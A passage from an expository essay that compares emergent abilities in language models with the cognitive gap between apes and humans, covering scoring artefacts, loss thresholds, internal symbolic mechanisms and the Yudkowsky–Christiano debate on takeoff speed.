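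Multiple-choice questions have a similar effect without involving several steps. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 30 per cent and a wrong one 35 per cent, and so scores nothing. If training shifts these to 34 and 33 per cent, it scores full marks. In a large collection of tests called BIG-Bench, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one for multiple choice and one requiring an exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced an emergent ability on purpose. Their networks got steadily better at classifying handwritten characters as they grew, but seemed to improve suddenly when success required classifying a whole series correctly.

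Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the correct sum is 9724, a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is out by 7,000. They also object that one of the smoother graphs uses a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 10 per cent to nearly 100 looks modest. Both objections are fair, and an accountant would need the total to be right. But partial credit is still useful for judging whether a larger model has an ability that a smaller one lacks, because gradual improvement would show in the steps.

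Schaeffer drew a broader conclusion when he told Stanford HAI that there was no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts. His results do not support this. A smooth curve shows that performance changed gradually, but it doesn't show whether the network can do things that its parts cannot. For example, four NAND gates wired together can detect whether two inputs differ, which no single NAND gate can do.

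### Pass-or-fail tests of apes

Many experiments with apes also give credit only for complete success. In Christie and colleagues' search game, apes chose the corresponding level of the box 45 per cent of the time and three-year-olds 68 per cent. If the researchers had counted only players who got three searches in a row right, and each search were independent, about 9 per cent of the apes and 31 per cent of the children would have passed. The children would then seem more than three times as good as the apes instead of one and a half times, and if passing required ten correct searches in a row, almost no ape would pass.

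Van Leeuwen's peanut machine was a test of this sort, because a chimpanzee that held the drawer open and put the ball in but never closed the drawer got nothing. Any test that reports how many animals reached a set standard is also of this sort. For example, six of 29 baboons learned to match pairs of shapes, but we can't tell from that figure whether the other 23 were guessing or had almost learned to do it.

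Small samples are a further problem. Premack's four untrained chimpanzees each had 180 trials of relational matching, which is usually too few to distinguish a chimpanzee that chooses correctly 55 per cent of the time from one that is guessing.

This caution can justify reading a large gap on a test as a small gap in the underlying skill, but not as no gap. It also does not apply when an animal shows no improvement on any single step, however often researchers test it.

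The same arithmetic might explain part of the archaeological record. If a toolmaker carries out each step correctly 90 per cent of the time and cannot repair mistakes, she will succeed with 73 per cent of three-step tools but only 15 per cent of 18-step tools, the most complex that Paige and Perreault counted. At 99 per cent reliability, those figures rise to 97 and 83 per cent. Slightly better memory or attention would therefore make complex tools practical for the first time, while making much less difference to simple ones.

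### Transitions that remain under smoother scoring

Some transitions remain even when researchers give partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by *loss*, a measure of how badly they predict the next token, instead of by size. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests.

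Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved as soon as the loss began to fall. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. The question format does not explain the difference, because scores on a reading test that also used multiple choice improved from the start.

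For the exam questions, the researchers also measured the probability a model gave to the right answer, which changes continuously. That probability, too, stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached the threshold, so the scoring rule cannot be the whole explanation. They did not repeat this check for the word problems, which require a model to get several steps right. Past the threshold, scores climbed gradually rather than jumping from failure to mastery.

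Chance also affects whether a network gains an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on training the same network many times from different random starting points. Berti and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same work, say that the researchers trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size on tasks such as counting and addition. Near the size where an ability appears, some networks learned the task well and others hardly at all, with few in between. This split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose smoothly. Researchers who train only one network of each size, as companies usually do with their largest models, would see a sudden jump the first time a network succeeded.

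Animals may vary in a similar way. If one chimpanzee in five could learn relational matching without symbols, a group of four would include none of these chimpanzees about 41 per cent of the time. The ability could therefore be fairly common despite Premack's result.

Berti and colleagues discuss two other findings, which differ on whether models improve suddenly. In 2025 Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large amount of ordinary web text. When the biographies fell below a certain share of the mixture, a model learned almost none of the facts, even after training on each one thousands of times. The threshold depended on the model's size and appeared in the loss as well as in test scores. In the same year, Sun and Wang examined the scores of several thousand published models on 12 tests and found no sharp transitions. But those models differed in design and training, so the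 average would look smooth even if each family improved suddenly at a different size.

At least one threshold follows from mathematics. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard kind of language model, cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, or successive stages of processing. A network with too few layers cannot learn the necessary circuit, however long it trains. This is a counterexample to the claim that emergent abilities are always a mirage. It also resembles the sequence model, in which a learner cannot find a rule until it can hold enough items.

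### What changes inside the network

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that whether an ability improves suddenly or smoothly cannot settle whether it is emergent. In their view, a system has emergent properties when it becomes organised so that a much shorter description is enough to predict what it will do. For example, an engineer can predict how water will flow through a pipe from its pressure and density, without following each molecule. This reorganisation can be gradual, and a sudden change may not be emergence. A computer program may fail until its author adds the last loop and then work perfectly, but it has not reorganised itself.

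This idea is stricter than weak emergence. Krakauer and colleagues want more evidence for language models than for water because training adjusts every parameter of a model to fit an enormous quantity of structured text, whereas water molecules are alike and follow simple rules. An impressive ability might therefore consist of many separate adjustments with no general principle behind them. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

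In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Llama3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, on short sequences of arbitrary tokens that followed one of two rules, ABA or ABB. A problem might be "lamp river lamp, seven cloud seven, glove moon", which the model should continue with "glove". The model was right 95 per cent of the time. The words are unrelated, so it could succeed only by using the pattern of sameness and difference.

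The researchers traced the answer to three groups of *attention heads*, components that bring in information from earlier in the text:

1. In the early layers, some heads compare the last word of each complete example with the words before it. The second "lamp" matches the first word, so these heads represent it as an A. In "lamp river river", they would represent the last word as a B.
2. In the middle layers, other heads use the earlier examples to work out which role comes next. Both examples ended with an A, so they predict another A.
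3. In the late layers, a third group finds the word that has this role in the unfinished example, which is "glove".

To check that the model used these representations, the researchers copied internal activity from one problem into another. They chose pairs of problems in which the same word had different roles, and the copied activity pushed the model towards the answer that the other role required. The first group of heads also produced similar output for the same role, whatever the word.

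This is the sort of organisation Krakauer and colleagues ask for, because "find the role, predict the next role, fetch the word" is a far shorter description than a list of 70 billion parameters. It also resembles keeping a role separate from whatever fills it, which Penn and colleagues think only human brains can do. The roles here are simpler than lover and beloved, because they depend only on sameness, but nobody built a system for handling roles into Llama.

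Whether growth produced the mechanism is a separate question. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules and varied the training material. They then altered the networks' internal activity to swap the A role for the B role, and measured how often the answer changed to fit the other rule. The answer almost never changed in a network trained on 200 different examples, but always changed in networks trained on at least 100,000. Larger vocabularies and more rules had a similar effect. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the answer changed 5 per cent of the time after training on two rules and 95 per cent after training on ten.

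The design of the network mattered much less than how varied its experience was. Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols, and the mechanism still appeared. It even appeared in multilayer perceptrons, which are much older and plainer networks. They did not test the effect of size, so the mechanism may still require a large enough network. But their results show that the same network, with the same capacity, can acquire an abstract mechanism or fail to, depending on how varied its experience is. This supports Wasserman's suspicion that apes may lack the right experiences and weakens the argument that handling roles needs a specially evolved system.

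One of Li and Webb's comparisons resembles the dispute over whether baboons understand sameness or just judge variety. In some training sets, each token appeared only in the A role or only in the B role. The networks solved nearly all ordinary test problems, but they did so by learning which tokens went with which role. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks with a small vocabulary failed, a weakness that the ordinary problems had not revealed.

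### Sudden, unpredictable or new in kind

People often run together three questions about an ability that appears with growth: whether the change was sudden, whether anyone could have predicted it, and whether the ability is new in kind. The answers vary independently:

| Case | Sudden? | Predictable? | New in kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's longer sums | Only if each answer is simply right or wrong | Largely, from accuracy on single digits | The scores do not show it |
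| Exam questions in Du's study | Improvement starts at a threshold, then is gradual | Not from the scores of weaker models | Nobody has looked for a new mechanism |
| A program that works once it is complete | Yes | Yes, by its author | No |
| Roles in Li and Webb's networks with small vocabularies | Yes, late in training | Not from ordinary test scores | Yes, the network solves the task in a new way |

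With a vocabulary of 50 or 100 tokens, networks first solved the task without representing roles. Li and Webb kept training them long after their scores had levelled off, and the symbolic mechanism then developed quite abruptly, a change in kind that could not be seen from the scores alone.

Failure to predict an ability is even weaker evidence that it is a new kind of ability. The philosopher Vladimír Havlík argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) that the abilities are genuinely emergent because they belong to the network as a whole, and nobody can in practice infer them from its neurons. He notes that changing a single starting weight by one part in ten billion can alter the trained network as much as restarting training with new random weights. But he accepts that a trained network with fixed weights is deterministic. Anyone with enough time could work out each answer from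 the weights and the input, so the emergence is weak, not strong.

An ability can also be new in kind but, in Adler's sense, only superficially different from what came before. If a network solves the retrieval problem because it has six layers instead of five, a threshold in a property that varies by degree explains the difference. The networks in Li and Webb's study, like the NAND gates, are harder to fit into Adler's scheme because the difference came from organisation.

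### From the ape–human gap to machines

Some writers on AI reason in the other direction and use the gap between apes and humans to predict what machines will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, made the argument in a 2008 debate and developed it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). It goes roughly as follows:

1. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have much the same general layout.
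2. The changes took a few million years, a short time in evolution, and there is no sign that natural selection had to work ever harder for each further improvement.
3. Yet humans went on to build spacecraft, and chimpanzees did not.
4. So modest improvements to a mind can bring vast gains in what it achieves, and the same may happen with AI.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the accumulation of culture. A chimpanzee needs to find food, avoid leopards and get on with its group. Simple changes that would have made it a much better engineer might have been possible for millions of years without spreading, because they hardly helped it survive. AI developers, by contrast, are always looking for useful abilities, so Christiano expected them to find the simple improvements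 early and AI to advance quickly but fairly continuously.

Christiano's point explains why a large gap could open between two similar species, but it is less convincing about the later stages of human evolution. Brains use a lot of energy, and those of our ancestors kept growing for about two million years, so selection must have favoured something that larger brains did. AI developers also don't aim at every ability that matters. The engineers who trained the first large language models mainly wanted to predict text, and several of the methods that Wei and colleagues list turned out to work only in large models.

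Because the accuracies of individual steps multiply, Yudkowsky and Christiano may each be right about something different. In a project with hundreds of steps, a small gain in reliability at each step can turn near-certain failure into regular success, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. But the underlying skill may still have improved smoothly, and someone who measured accuracy on the individual steps could have predicted the success, which is closer to Christiano's view.

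Others think both arguments give brains too much credit. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, attributed much of the human advantage to culture. In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, so once humans could pass on most of what they learned, their abilities grew quickly without much change in how their brains learned. Humans had much the same brain for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a spacecraft, so that achievement, at least, owes more to cumulative culture than to brains.

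Language is an efficient way to pass on a skill. Krakauer and colleagues describe experiments in which monkeys and humans learned two sets of associations between arbitrary symbols. Both could work out by trial and error that there were two contexts, and their brains came to represent the contexts in a similar pattern. Humans who were given a verbal explanation could form the same pattern in minutes. In this case, instruction helped people learn faster, but monkeys could also form the pattern without it.

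If culture explains most of the gap between apes and humans, the gap is a poor guide to what larger machines will do. Language models already start with a large share of what people have written down, so they cannot gain that knowledge a second time. They might gain from a different kind of transmission, because engineers can copy everything one model has learned into another, which no human teacher can do. We cannot tell from the gap how much that would help. We also cannot tell how much brain size, wiring, length of childhood or culture each contributes, because the gap is a single case in which all four changed.

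### What language models inherit

By late 2026, language models could do abstract reasoning that would have settled many earlier arguments about machines. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, which was enough for a gold medal. The models worked within the contestants' time limit and wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

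Li and Webb note that researchers still debate whether success on abstract reasoning tests reflects real abstraction or superficial patterns in the training text. Such patterns could explain a correct answer to a familiar puzzle, but they do not explain well how the models wrote complete proofs for problems that were new to them. Adler thought that concepts let people understand things that no one could ever perceive. Both models solved an Olympiad problem about infinite sequences of whole numbers, which no one could perceive.

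This is strong evidence that a material system can reason abstractly. It is much weaker evidence about premise 2, because a language model learns from text by people who could already abstract, weigh reasons and understand each other's beliefs, rather than starting with only simple capacities and ordinary experience. When a novelist explains that a character looked in the cupboard because she did not know the chocolate was gone, the sentence already contains the concept of a false belief. Mathematical papers contain abstractions that people developed over thousands of years, written in a notation that leaves out most sensory detail.

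Krakauer and colleagues suggest that language might be a nearly complete, compressed description of the world, a record of how people think, or a kind of programming language that sets up new computations in the network. They regard none of these as established. But if any of them is right, some of the organisation in a trained model came from the text, and the more organisation the text contained, the less the model had to develop for itself. A child also inherits a language, but she hears far less of it than a model reads, and she can see and handle many of the things people talk about.

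Training on human text therefore favors the view that language and culture build the higher faculties over the view that larger brains are enough. A general learning method, given enough capacity and the written record of human thought, can learn abilities that apes do not have. This does not show what the same method would have learned from an ape's experience.

Li and Webb's small networks come closer to an answer because they learned abstract roles from meaningless tokens, without any human writing. But the researchers gave them separate symbols and thousands of problems that rewarded finding the rule. A young ape has to pick out objects from a changing scene, and may go weeks without meeting a situation where it helps to notice that two pairs show the same relation. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on more natural material, 61 hours of recordings from a camera on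 one small child's head. The network learned to match words such as "ball" with pictures, but the recordings included the parents' speech, and balls are easy to see. To test premise 2, a network would have to learn from sights, sounds, movements and rewards alone, with no words, and then match relations between unfamiliar things.
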